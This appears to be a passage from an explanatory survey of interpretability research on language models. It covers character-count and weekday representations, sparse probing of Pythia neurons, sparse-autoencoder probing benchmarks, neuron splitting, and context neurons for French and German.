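Removing the count's dimensions from an early layer greatly increased the loss only when the next token was a line break. The researchers also replaced the count in the aluminum example. They subtracted the average vector for a count of 42 and added the average vector for another count, at the last two tokens and in three adjacent layers. Changing only the curve's six dimensions changed whether the model predicted a line break.

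The researchers then used the mechanism to predict a mistake the model would make. Some of the heads that attend to line breaks also attend to "@@", which marks sections in listings of code changes. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum example without changing the line length, these heads attended to it as well, and the model failed to predict the line break. Of 180 two-character strings they tried, most left the line break as the top prediction. The few that seriously disrupted the prediction mostly looked like code, and strings that drew more of the heads' attention away from line breaks tended to disrupt it more. The "@@" result is strong evidence for the mechanism because the researchers chose the string from what they knew about the heads rather than by trial and error.

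Gurnee and colleagues didn't work out how Haiku determines the line width when several previous lines differ slightly in length, or how it handles words made of several tokens.

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied the same task in Llama-3.1-8B, where the character count also lies on a helix. They trained the model to make the helix more regular, without training it on its predictions. Its average error in placing line breaks fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3. Ordinary training on the predictions reduced the error to 4.6.

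But the shape may not be the whole explanation. In a similar experiment, Todd and colleagues tested a model on questions such as "What month is four months after June?" Training on the geometry raised accuracy from 36.3% to 73.3%. When they copied only the improved geometry back into the original model, accuracy was 37.3%, no better than after copying random dimensions. So the training must also have changed something outside the dimensions it targeted.

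### Ten features or one variable?

We can describe Haiku's representation of the character count as ten discrete features or one continuous variable. Both descriptions fit the activations well, and Gurnee and colleagues treat them as two views of the same object.

If the ten latents are natural units, other dictionaries should contain the same ones. Dictionaries of three sizes did contain latents with very similar ranges, and Gurnee and colleagues conclude that this way of dividing the curve is "in some sense *canonical*". This is some evidence against the worry that larger dictionaries would keep cutting a manifold into finer pieces. But all dictionaries of this kind are trained to have few active latents, so the agreement may come from the method. Some splitting also occurred. Three latents covered roughly the same range of counts, but one was active at all line widths, another mainly in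 wide lines and the third mainly near the end of a line.

The continuous description predicts that a head can treat the whole curve the same way, with no special role for the ten latents' positions. After the researchers found one boundary head, this description also led them to expect, correctly, that they would find more, because one head could not produce a curved output from inputs with so little curvature.

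Describing the mechanism as a list of latents makes it look more complicated than it is. With ten latents for the count and ten for the width, we might need a hundred numbers to describe what one head does, but if we describe it as a rotation, we need only an offset. Gurnee and colleagues call this the "complexity tax". A list can also mislead anyone who tries to control the model. Bhalla and colleagues point out that a latent covering one patch of a curve gives a direction that leads off the curve, so turning up the latent doesn't move the representation along to the next value.

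To find the continuous description, researchers have to know which variable to look for. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to study line breaking without latents, but made little progress because they were training probes for the wrong quantities. They found the curve only after using the latents to identify what the model was tracking.

Both descriptions fit the activations, so a better test is whether later layers respond differently to points between the latents than to points at their centres. Researchers have run this kind of test on the days of the week.

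### Circles for days and months

Days and months repeat, so a circle is a natural way to represent them. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for such shapes by grouping sparse-autoencoder latents with similar directions. They found circles for days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and one for the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2.

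Engels and colleagues wanted to distinguish real multidimensional features from combinations of simpler ones. A two-dimensional feature is reducible if it splits into two independent parts, as latitude and longitude might, or into parts that never occur together, as when each breed of dog has its own direction. A circle doesn't split either way, because each coordinate limits the other and both are usually nonzero. Real activations satisfy the definition only approximately, so they measured degrees of reducibility. Out of 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents, the three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th for irreducibility.

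To test whether models use the circles, the researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 weekday questions and 10 month questions correctly. In early layers of Mistral and Llama 3 8B, the researchers moved the representation of the starting day to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with averages. This changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did.

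Later layers use the circle to identify the day in the question, but the model doesn't necessarily get the answer by moving around it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 into February. When the researchers copied this intermediate result from month questions into unrelated sums, the model gave the predicted number, or that number plus 100, more than 60% of the time.

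Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. The same neurons handle addition with months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. They form groups that follow the sum in cycles of lengths such as 2, 5 and 10. The model therefore adds using circular codes for numbers rather than for months.

Olah's test for whether the weekday circle is continuous was to check if a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues ran a similar test on Mistral and found that "very early on Monday" moved towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday.

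Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found similar but small shifts in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees on the weekday circle, where neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of about the same size. The researchers also gave the model sentences that ended just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the day halfway to its neighbour changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while moving it equally far in a separate time-of-day direction changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model therefore represents the time of day almost entirely outside the weekday circle.

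Uncertainty between two days also leaves the gap between them on the circle unfilled. With prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", greater uncertainty moved the representation towards the centre of the circle rather than round it.

The test of later layers gave a similar result. When Gupta and colleagues moved a representation around the circle at a steady speed in layer 2, the output changed little near each day and quickly between days. When they did the same in layer 28, near the end of the model, the output changed smoothly. A smooth change in the output, like the one Bhalla and colleagues found between Wednesday and Thursday, is therefore weak evidence that the representation is continuous.

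In this model, the weekdays seem to be seven discrete states arranged in a circle. But part of the step pattern comes from the output scores for the day names, and Gupta and colleagues warn that weekdays may be especially likely to look discrete because there are only seven. Character counts are much closer together, and the model's estimates of them are blurred over several characters. Running the same test on the counting curve would show whether its ten latents mark stable states or arbitrary points.

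### Linear and one-dimensional features

Olah's note for Anthropic distinguishes two meanings of the common claim that language models represent features linearly. One is that each feature is one-dimensional, meaning it has a single direction. The other is that features combine by addition and that a feature's vector scales with its intensity. A feature that is linear in this second sense can have several dimensions.

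The weekday circle can be linear in this sense. Tuesday and Wednesday are at different angles, and doubling the strength of "Tuesday" doubles the length of its vector without changing the angle. Engels and colleagues agree, and say their title means only that not all features are one-dimensional.

A linear probe explains 98.5% of the variance in Haiku's character count after layer 1, even though the count lies on a curve in six dimensions. Similarly, height increases steadily along a helix, so the height alone is enough to find a point's position on it. The probe shows that one direction contains the count, but the model may use other directions too.

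Olah thinks linearity matters more than the number of dimensions. If features combine by addition, researchers can adapt most of their methods to multidimensional ones, but if they don't, it is unclear how to interpret a model's weights. Olah accepts that any multidimensional feature can probably also be described as a set of one-dimensional ones, which could make this definition too loose. He suggests continuity as a reason to prefer the multidimensional description. By that standard, the evidence from Gupta and colleagues favours describing the weekdays as seven related features, despite their circular arrangement.

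### Could a list of features describe a whole model?

According to the strong feature hypothesis, everything a model computes with is a feature with its own direction and a meaning people can understand in isolation. A long enough list of features would then completely describe the model, and we could check the list for anything dangerous. A weaker hypothesis, that many important things have directions, has much better support.

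One problem is that some features may make sense only as steps in a computation, like the counter in a program's loop. The line-breaking latents were hard to understand in isolation. When Gurnee and colleagues looked at the texts that activated them, dozens seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and the researchers could tell them apart only by testing them on specially constructed text. But with those tests, they found latents for every important step. The problem may be the usual way of labelling latents rather than the idea that each step has one.

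A model can also use a fact without having a feature for it. A chess program may choose the better of two moves by searching thousands of continuations, without storing a reason for its choice. Similarly, Haiku's early attention heads rely on tokens being about four characters long on average. This fact is built into the heads' weights, so the model can use it without a feature for it. We could describe those weights as connections between features, but a complete description of the model would then need the connections as well as the list of features.

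This disagreement affects how many features we should expect to find. In a separate note for Anthropic, Olah notes that a dictionary of 13 million latents had features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude has also learned about small coffee shops and street intersections there. He infers that Claude probably has at least a hundred times as many features, most of them very rare and perhaps impossible to find. His inference depends on the model having a feature for each thing it has learned. If Claude can work out some answers by combining common features, or by using rules in its weights, many of those missing features may not exist.

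An incomplete list of features can still show that a model represents something dangerous. To show that it doesn't, we would need a complete list, and the strong feature hypothesis would have to be true.

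## Finding the neurons that carry a feature with sparse probes

To use a sparse probe, researchers choose a feature, such as "this text is French", and look for the few neurons that predict it best. With a sparse autoencoder, they get a list of latents first and then have to work out what each one means. In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probes to search for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models.

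### Training a sparse probe

The method needs labelled text, a model whose activations we can record, and a simple classifier. To find neurons for the phrase "social security", for example:

1. Collect short passages and label them by how they end. Gurnee and colleagues used 2,000 that end in the phrase, 4,000 that end in "social" followed by a different word, and 4,000 that end in "security" after a different word.
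2. Run the model on each passage and record the activation of every neuron in one MLP layer at the last token. This gives a table with one row per passage and one column per neuron.
3. Choose k of the columns.
4. Fit a logistic classifier to some of the rows. It estimates the probability that the phrase is present as σ(c₀ + c₁n₁ + … + cₖnₖ), where n₁ to nₖ are the activations of the chosen neurons, the c's are the weights to fit, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the token-loss curves.
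5. Test the classifier on the remaining rows.
6. Repeat for every layer and keep the best result.

Some features, such as the language of a text, belong to a whole passage rather than to one token. To probe for language, Gurnee and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over the passage and trained the classifier on the averages. Averaging loses the information about which tokens activated the neuron. A neuron that is active only on French nouns has a high average in French text, so the probe can't distinguish it from one that is active on every French word.

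### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 tokens are French, and that a neuron is active on 95 of these and on 30 others. Its precision is the share of its active tokens that are French, 95/125 = 0.76. Its recall is the share of French tokens on which it is active, 95/100 = 0.95. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.84.

Accuracy would be less informative than F1 here. The neuron classifies 96.5% of the tokens correctly, but a classifier that never predicts French would still get 90% right, with a recall and F1 of zero.

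High recall with low precision suggests that a neuron responds to something broader than the label, or to several unrelated things. For example, a neuron in Pythia-6.9B was active on every passive verb, but also on neighbouring prepositions and some other participles. High precision with low recall suggests that a neuron responds to something narrower than the label. Another neuron in the same model was active on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive ones. These errors occur because the grammatical categories in the labels don't match the ones the model uses, not because the neurons are poor detectors of their own features.

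Precision also depends on how common the feature is in the test data. If only 100 out of 10,000 tokens are French and the neuron makes mistakes at the same rate, it is active on 330 other tokens instead of 30. Its precision falls to 0.22 and its F1 to 0.36. Probing datasets usually contain far more positive examples than ordinary text does. In the compound-word data, one passage in five ends in the target phrase, so a high F1 there is weak evidence of how often the neuron would be wrong on a random web page.

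### Choosing the neurons

A layer of Pythia-6.9B has 16,384 neurons, which form about 134 million pairs, 733 billion triples and 10²⁹ sets of eight. Finding the best set is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

Scoring neurons one at a time is quick, but it can miss the best set of neurons. If neuron A's activation is the feature plus some noise, and neuron B's is the same noise alone, B predicts nothing by itself, yet A − B gives the feature exactly. Scoring this way can also select redundant neurons. If the two highest-scoring neurons are copies of each other, using both is no better than using one.

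The simplest rule scores each neuron separately by the difference between its average activation on positive examples and its average on negative ones, then keeps the k neurons with the largest differences. Another rule uses mutual information, the amount by which knowing a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about the label. This can pick out a neuron that is moderately active on French and either silent or very active on everything else, though a logistic classifier couldn't make much use of that neuron alone.

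Other rules consider the neurons together. With L1 weights, researchers train one classifier on all the candidate neurons, using an L1 penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero, and keep the k neurons with the largest weights. With adaptive thresholding, they train a classifier on many neurons (256 in this case), drop those with the smallest weights, and retrain on the rest, repeating until one neuron is left. Retraining matters because a neuron's best weight depends on which other neurons the classifier uses.

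Optimal sparse probing uses a cutting-plane algorithm to search directly for the best set of neurons. The algorithm keeps a lower bound on the loss of every possible set. It repeatedly picks the set with the lowest bound, computes that set's actual loss, and uses the result to add a constraint, called a cutting plane, that tightens the bounds on other sets. The search ends when no remaining set has a bound below the best loss found so far, usually long before the algorithm has tried every set.

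In practice, Gurnee and colleagues could guarantee much less. They gave this search only the 50 neurons with the largest differences of means, so it would never have seen neuron B. They also stopped it after a minute, and it often ran out of time. They tested several of the rules on all their features and models, taking the best layer for each:

| Rule | F1 with 1 neuron | F1 with 8 neurons | Time (seconds) |
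|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Difference of means | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32 |
| L1 weights | 0.818 | 0.906 | 8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53 |

The difference of means did about as well as the slower rules, and no rule beat it for a single neuron. Eight random neurons scored 0.755, so a score like 0.8 with eight chosen neurons isn't strong evidence that those eight have anything special to do with the feature.

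These rules all used the same kind of final classifier, so the differences between their results reflect the choice of neurons. Many earlier studies used one classifier both to rank the neurons and to test the ranking. Antverg and Belinkov (2021) showed why this is a problem in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*. They studied multilingual BERT, an older language model, and used "neuron" to mean one of the 768 coordinates of its word vectors rather than an MLP neuron. They paired different rankings with two classifiers, one linear and one that assumes activations follow a bell curve, and tested them on 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer.

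In almost half of these cases, the best-ranked neurons beat random ones, and random ones beat the worst-ranked, with either classifier. In the others, the choice of classifier could matter more than the choice of neurons, with one classifier doing better on random or even the worst-ranked neurons than the other did on its own top-ranked ones. The bell-curve classifier did well partly by memorising which words had which label. With small sets of neurons, the linear classifier did better using the other method's ranking than its own.

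So a high score may come from a good classifier rather than from well-chosen neurons. A logistic classifier with one or two inputs can't memorise much, which is one reason to keep k small. Antverg and Belinkov also found that the neurons that best predict an attribute are often not the ones that change the model's output most when altered.

### "Social security" and other compound words

A model receives "social security" as two tokens, but the phrase means something different from either word. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that detect 21 such phrases, including "prime factors", "blood pressure" and "living room". For each phrase, they found many neurons that each distinguished it almost perfectly from passages with only one of its words.

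When the researchers recorded the same neurons on hundreds of millions of tokens of ordinary text, the neurons were active on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. They were not dedicated to single phrases, as the probe results had suggested. One neuron in the smallest model responded to "prime factors" and also to "International Coven", the beginning of "International Covenant". The probe never had to distinguish these two phrases, because every negative example contained either "prime" or "factors".

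The researchers then took three neurons from one layer that all responded to "social security". Each was more active on some unrelated phrases than on "social security", so no threshold on a single neuron could isolate the phrase. But the sum of the three activations separated it almost completely from every other combination of tokens they observed.

This works because the neurons have different false positives. Suppose all three have an activation of 3 on "social security". The first also has an activation of 5 on "credit card", the second on "high school" and the third on "side effects". With any single neuron, a threshold low enough to detect "social security" also picks up one of the other phrases. But the sum of the three activations is 9 for "social security" and only 5 for each of the others.

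Superposition works best for features that rarely occur together, and no two of these phrases can end at the same token. With mutually exclusive features, even two dimensions are enough for any number of them. The arrangement of three features around a circle also works for n features if we make every direction α long and add a constant b to each reading before applying ReLU. The result is 1 for the correct feature and 0 for all the others when

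α²(1 − cos(2π/n)) = 1 and b = −α² cos(2π/n).

As the number of features rises from five to 100, α² rises from about 1.4 to about 507, and b falls from about −0.4 to about −506. Packing in more features therefore takes longer vectors and a more negative constant. Gurnee and colleagues looked for this pattern in the Pythia models by multiplying the length of each neuron's input vector by its constant. The product was very different in the early layers, in the direction they expected, and they concluded that the first quarter of the MLP layers uses much more superposition than the rest.

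The weights are only suggestive evidence of superposition. The formula describes how to store features in a small space and recover them, but the layers also have to compute those features, and something else could produce the same pattern of weights. The case for superposition also depends on there being more features than neurons, which nobody can check by looking at three neurons. Gurnee and colleagues think there obviously are more, because models recognise so many phrases, names and facts.

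To test whether features line up with neurons at all, the researchers compared the 50 best single neurons for each phrase with the 50 best directions from a random set of axes. In the early layers of Pythia-1B, the neurons predicted the phrases better, so the features line up with neurons to some extent. Each phrase was still spread over several neurons, with one to five usually standing out, followed by a long tail of weaker ones.

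### Where a good score misleads

The negative examples largely determine which neurons a probe finds. To find a neuron for politicians, a researcher might use politicians' names as positive examples and other people's names as negative ones. But a neuron for politics in general would also separate the two groups, since the data contain no other political text. If the negative examples are random tokens instead, few of them will be names, so a neuron for people in general might separate the groups. A good dataset needs negative examples that resemble the positive ones in as many different ways as possible, so the researcher has to guess in advance what else a neuron might respond to.

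Random sampling can also miss a category of errors. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that scored above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and section headings accounted for the rest. If a paper has 10,000 tokens, with 15 in its title and 20 in its headings, a random sample of 60 non-title tokens will usually include no headings. Even a plot of the distribution over all the tokens would barely show the headings, which make up only 0.2% of the negative examples. The researchers noticed the headings by counting activations instead of comparing distributions.

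The texts that activate a neuron most can also mislead. When Gurnee and colleagues ran the "prime factors" neuron on 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on part of German words beginning with "Schönhe". A researcher who looked only at these would think the neuron detected a German word fragment. Averaging a neuron's activation for each token in the vocabulary gives a broader picture. These averages showed that neurons which had seemed to detect particular kinds of athlete were active on all sorts of words about those sports, except for the ice-hockey neuron, which responded to Canada.

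The athletes also show why a feature that needs several neurons isn't necessarily in superposition. Suppose a model has no neuron for athletes in general but has five perfectly precise neurons, each for a different sport. If athletes are split equally among these sports, the best single neuron has a recall of 0.2 and an F1 of 0.33, while all five together score 1. A probe for "social security" also improves when it can use more neurons, but those neurons are polysemantic, while each sport neuron has a clear meaning and "athlete" is just a label for the group.

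We can distinguish these two cases by checking which neurons are active together. Only one sport neuron is active for most athletes, while all three "social security" neurons are active on the phrase. But this test fails when a feature is a combination of simpler ones. Gurnee and colleagues found separate neurons for a person's sex, for whether the person is alive and for particular sports. A probe for living female footballers would need one of each, and all three would be active at once. To tell this apart from superposition, a researcher has to find out what else each neuron responds to.

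A sparse probe can also miss neurons that carry the feature. If two neurons contain the same information, the probe needs only one, so to find them all, researchers have to remove the ones they have found and search again. Some features aren't carried by any small group of neurons. When Gurnee and colleagues probed for whether a factual statement was false, probes that used only a few neurons did badly, and accuracy kept rising until it reached 90% with about 1,024 neurons. They suspect that even this probe detected signs of an unexpected word rather than falsehood itself.

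### Probing latents instead of neurons

The same method works on the latents of a sparse autoencoder, and researchers now use it to grade those latents. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes sparse probing as one of the measures in *SAEBench* (2025), a standard set of tests. If a probe can classify text by language or by a person's profession using very few latents, this counts as evidence that the latents match those concepts. *AdaptiveK* (2025) describes a version with 35 tasks, in which the probe gets the one, two or five latents that differ most between positive and negative examples.

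A high grade doesn't show that the latents improve on earlier methods. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the latents with ordinary probes, which use the whole activation vector, on 113 yes-or-no tasks. The paper measured success by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so guessing gets 0.5.

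For each of 113 tasks, the researchers trained several kinds of probe on Gemma-2-9B and chose the one that did best on validation data. They then repeated the selection with probes on 16 or 128 latents included. The latent probes did best on 14 tasks, but including them slightly lowered average performance on the test data. They also gave no consistent advantage with little training data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels, conditions in which the researchers had expected interpretable latents to help.

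Single latents had the same problems as single neurons. One latent detected "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 when the researchers translated the text into French, where it did not activate on the phrase. The latent was narrower than its label, which the researchers could not have learned from the English data alone. Another latent distinguished AI-written from human text with an AUC of 0.82, but it mainly responded to punctuation. The AI texts in the dataset ended in a full stop more often than the human ones. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that an ordinary probe led to the same discovery.

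This comparison doesn't settle whether latents are better than neurons, because the ordinary probes used every coordinate of the residual stream. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that researchers should test new dictionary methods against MLP neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested eight transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models this way in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026). They used the same 113 tasks, kept only the most active neurons on each token, and treated a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate features. The neurons did at least as well as the transcoder latents in every model.

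The tasks on which latents did better were consistently the two-word phrases from Gurnee and colleagues' study, so Shabalin and Piotrowski extended the test to 1,500 phrases. Single neurons still had an average AUC of 0.988, but the text that activated each chosen unit most strongly contained the right phrase for 75.6% of the latents and almost none of the neurons. Although such a high AUC would normally suggest that there was a neuron for nearly every phrase, the probes had picked neurons that responded more strongly to something else. This repeated the "social security" result from three years earlier, with newer models and seventy times as many phrases.

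The share was higher, at 20.1%, for neurons in Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model that has many more neurons per layer but uses only some of them on each token. We would expect this if phrases share neurons because there are too few for each phrase to have its own, though the model differs from the others in many ways.

It is less clear that the latents are the units the model itself uses. Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained transcoders from different random starting points and found that, in most configurations, more than half of the latents that reappeared closely matched single neurons. Latents without such a match were much less stable, and they are unsure how far the model itself represents the phrases the transcoders found. Judging neurons by their strongest activation can also miss those that work in groups. All three "social security" neurons would fail that test, even though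 their sum identifies the phrase almost perfectly.

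## How feature neurons differ between models of 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters

A larger model has more neurons, so more features could each have their own neuron. To see whether this happens, Gurnee and colleagues probed for the same features in seven Pythia models, which range from 12,288 to 524,288 neurons. Their ten groups of features contain 157 yes-or-no labels, though some are opposites, such as "male" and "female".

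### Which features need fewer neurons

For each label and layer, the researchers used adaptive thresholding to shrink a probe from 256 neurons to one. For each probe size, they took the best layer's F1 score and averaged it over the labels in the group. If one neuron scores almost as well as 256, the feature is concentrated in that neuron. If the score keeps rising as neurons are added, the feature is spread out.

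On average, larger models concentrated features in fewer neurons, but some groups didn't follow the trend:

| Group | Labels | Examples | Change in larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming languages | 9 | Python, Go, HTML | More concentrated |
| Facts about people | 17 | politician, baseball player | More concentrated |
| Parts of speech | 16 | verb, pronoun | Little change |
| Compound words | 21 | "blood pressure" | Little change |
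| Plain text | 11 | all capitals, all digits | Some of the simplest were less concentrated |

The plain-text labels depend only on the token itself, as do prefixes and suffixes. Gurnee and colleagues probed for prefixes and suffixes too, but found no small set of neurons for them in any model. They suggest that such neurons are unnecessary because the token's vector already contains the information. But the vector should also contain information about capital letters, and small models do seem to have neurons for those, so this explanation can't be complete.

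The best single neuron for each label varied more than the group averages. Some features had a dedicated neuron only in the larger models. Others had a good one in small models but a worse one in large models. Many features hardly changed, and some dedicated neurons appeared at some sizes without an obvious pattern.

### Other reasons for a trend

A single neuron can score better in a larger model without the feature being more concentrated. For example, the best neuron for "politician" might score 0.65 in a small model and 0.80 in a large one, while 256 neurons together score 0.70 and 0.85. The large model contains more information about who is a politician, but in both models the single neuron scores 0.05 lower than the group of 256. This matters most for facts about people, since small models store fewer of them.

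A larger model also has more neurons that could match a label by chance. If every neuron had a 1-in-100,000 chance of closely matching a given label by accident, the chance of at least one match would be about 12% in the smallest model and over 99% in the largest. The label would then seem to have gained a dedicated neuron. Gurnee and colleagues compared their probes with classifiers that used random combinations of neurons, but they did not pick the best of these from a large pool. Their comparison for compound words in Pythia-1B, between the 50 best neurons and the 50 best random directions, comes closer to accounting for this selection. Running it for every label at every model size would show whether the advantage of real neurons grows.

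To save time, they also trained probes only on the 1,024 neurons per layer with the largest difference of means. That is half the neurons in a layer of the smallest model but a sixteenth of those in a layer of the largest. If the excluded neurons would have improved the probes that use more neurons, features in the large models look more concentrated in a few neurons than they are.

With one training run per size, chance can look like a trend too. Suppose each run has a 50% chance of producing a dedicated neuron for a given feature, whatever the model's size. Seven models then have 128 equally likely patterns of presence and absence. The neuron is missing up to some size and present in every larger model in six of these patterns, so about seven of 157 such independent features would seem to gain a neuron with scale.

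All seven models also come from an early version of one family, which EleutherAI has since updated. Gurnee and colleagues expect their basic findings to hold for much larger models, but accept that they may have missed something that happens only in larger ones. They are less confident about continuous features, since they tested only yes-or-no labels.

### Neuron splitting

To explain why some features become less concentrated, Gurnee and colleagues borrowed an idea from Anthropic. In *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained language models of up to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters with SoLU, a new nonlinearity meant to make neurons easier to interpret. SoLU makes strongly active neurons suppress weaker ones in the same layer, so the inputs (4, 1, 4, 1) become roughly (2, 0, 2, 0).

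The researchers noticed that one neuron in a small model sometimes seemed to correspond to several in a larger one, which they called neuron splitting. For example, a small model had a neuron for hexadecimal numbers, which use the digits 0 to 9 and the letters A to F, while a larger model had neurons for particular hexadecimal characters, such as "3". Another small-model neuron responded to tokens that also occur in English, such as "die", when the context was German. A larger model had a neuron just for the German "die".

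This was an informal observation, one of several patterns they hadn't investigated in detail. SoLU may also have encouraged the splitting. A general neuron and a specific one suppress each other when both are active on the same token, so a model with only specific neurons might do better. The sparsity penalty in a sparse autoencoder can split latents for a similar reason. Pythia's nonlinearity doesn't cause this suppression.

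Gurnee and colleagues give the example of text in capital letters. A small model might have one neuron for it, while a large model might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and people shouting on the internet. As with the neurons for different sports, a probe would then need several neurons to detect the whole category. The feature would look less concentrated in the larger model, even though that model distinguishes more kinds of text.

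Elhage and colleagues also looked at neurons without choosing a feature first. They picked 60 at random from each model and spent a minute or two on each, looking for one theme that covered at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models without SoLU, they found such a theme for about 35% of neurons at most sizes and 33% in the 64-layer model. They saw no sign that this share grows with model size. More features could still get their own neurons in larger models, because those models have many more neurons.

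But the measurement is rough, because a sample of 60 has a standard error of about six percentage points and the neurons in the largest model may have represented subtler concepts that take longer to recognise. Elhage and colleagues have since become more pessimistic about the method, because a neuron with one clear theme when strongly active can respond to many other things when weakly active.

### Two explanations that can fit any result

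Gurnee and colleagues used the quantisation hypothesis to explain why some features became more concentrated. On their account, even small models have learned common and useful features, such as parts of speech, and represent them much as large models do. Rarer features, such as a person's occupation, get their own neuron only in models large enough to have learned them.

With splitting added, this account can explain every possible trend. If the best neuron for a feature improves with model size, larger models have learned the feature. If it stays the same, the small models had already learned the feature. If it gets worse, the feature has split, and if it improves and then gets worse, larger models first learned the feature and then split it. Both explanations may be right, but the probing results aren't evidence for the quantisation hypothesis, because the opposite results would have fitted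 equally well.

The hypothesis also leaves open how many neurons a skill should use. Two models may have learned a feature equally well even if one uses five neurons for it and the other uses one.

The hypothesis predicts which features should get neurons first as models grow. Pythia's training text is public, so researchers could count how often each programming language occurs in it and predict which languages should get a neuron in the smallest models. If rare languages got neurons before common ones, that would be hard to reconcile with the idea that models learn the most frequently useful things first. The test would need care, because a rare feature could be more useful each time it occurs.

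Gurnee and colleagues suggest training a probe to predict a coarse neuron's activation from the sum of a few finer neurons' activations, but they leave this more direct test of splitting for future work. Researchers could run a small and a large Pythia model on the same text, record the all-capitals neuron in the small model, and search the large model for a few neurons whose activations add up to the same values. If the neuron has split, the sum should predict its activation well, but no single neuron in the large model should. Each of the few neurons should also respond to its own kind of capitalised text, and usually only one should be active at a time. If several seemingly unrelated neurons were active on every capitalised token, superposition would be a better explanation.

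Researchers would need to check the search's results on new text, since among half a million neurons some set will match the first sample by luck. Even a good match wouldn't show that a neuron had split, because the two models were trained separately and the large one may never have had a general neuron for capitals. To see a neuron split, researchers would have to follow one model through its training checkpoints.

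### Removing the French neuron

Context neurons respond to the kind of text a token appears in. Gurnee and colleagues expected context features to have dedicated neurons, because knowing that a text is French helps with every word in it. They also thought these features would be harder to pack into shared neurons than features for compound words, because a text can be both French and legal, and a model has to infer the language from many small clues.

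Some single neurons in these models respond to French, to code in the programming language Go or to documents from the US patent office, among other contexts. These neurons may serve partly to distinguish between uses of the same token. Many programming languages use the word "return", for example, but one neuron in Pythia-1B is active on it only in Go code.

It is hard to say exactly what such a neuron represents. The French neuron also activates on French names in English text, and many of the code neurons switch off inside comments, which programmers write in ordinary language. All of the language data comes from proceedings of the European Parliament, so a neuron could in principle respond to a style or topic associated with one language there rather than the language itself.

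To see whether the models used these neurons, the researchers set one neuron at a time to zero on every token and measured the loss. The loss rose on the kind of text the neuron responds to and barely changed on other text. Setting one neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by an average of 8% in the 70-million-parameter model, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

So the effect was 40 times smaller in a model with about 43 times as many neurons. Two measurements are too few to establish a rule, but we would get nearly this result if a fixed share of all neurons helped with French and each of them contributed equally. The larger model also has about 100 times as many parameters and 8 times as many neurons per layer, and there is no independent reason to base the comparison on total neurons. The absolute effect would differ by more than 40 times if the larger model started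 with a lower loss on French text. For example, if the loss were 3 units in the small model and 2 in the large one, the increases would be 0.24 and 0.004, a 60-fold difference.

Feature neurons in the two models may not be comparable, because a neuron can detect a language very well yet contribute almost nothing to predictions. Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) showed this for German in Pythia-70M in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*. They searched the model's training checkpoints for neurons that could distinguish German from English and found 229 that reached an F1 of at least 0.85 at some point. Most were good detectors for only a short time early in training, and removing them one at a time usually had no noticeable effect on the loss.

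When the researchers held one neuron in the fourth layer at its average activation for English text, however, the fully trained model's loss on German rose by more than 10%. If they had chosen another good German detector, they might have measured an effect close to zero. Similarly, the neuron that best identified French in the largest Pythia model may not have been the one the model relied on most, in which case 0.2% understates how much a single neuron can matter at that size.

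### How the small model came to depend on one neuron

Quirke and colleagues also followed the German neuron through training. It quickly became a good detector, reaching an F1 of 0.9 by checkpoint 13 and 0.97 by checkpoint 30. The model came to rely on it much more slowly. Removing the neuron raised the model's loss on German text by 0.4% at checkpoint 20 and by over 10% at checkpoint 100, though the neuron improved little as a detector for most of that time.

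The German neuron directly raises the probability of common German tokens and enables neurons in later layers that continue familiar German sequences of three tokens. On sequences selected because the German neuron mattered for them, removing it from the finished model more than doubled the loss. These sequences aren't typical of all German text. Early in training, the model could already predict them almost as well without the German neuron. It later connected that neuron to the ones that continue sequences, with little further improvement in its predictions.

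It isn't clear why the model learned this connection. Quirke and colleagues speculate that it reduces interference. If many three-token sequences share neurons, parts of unrelated text might weakly activate the neurons for a German sequence, and requiring the German neuron to be active as well would prevent most of these errors.

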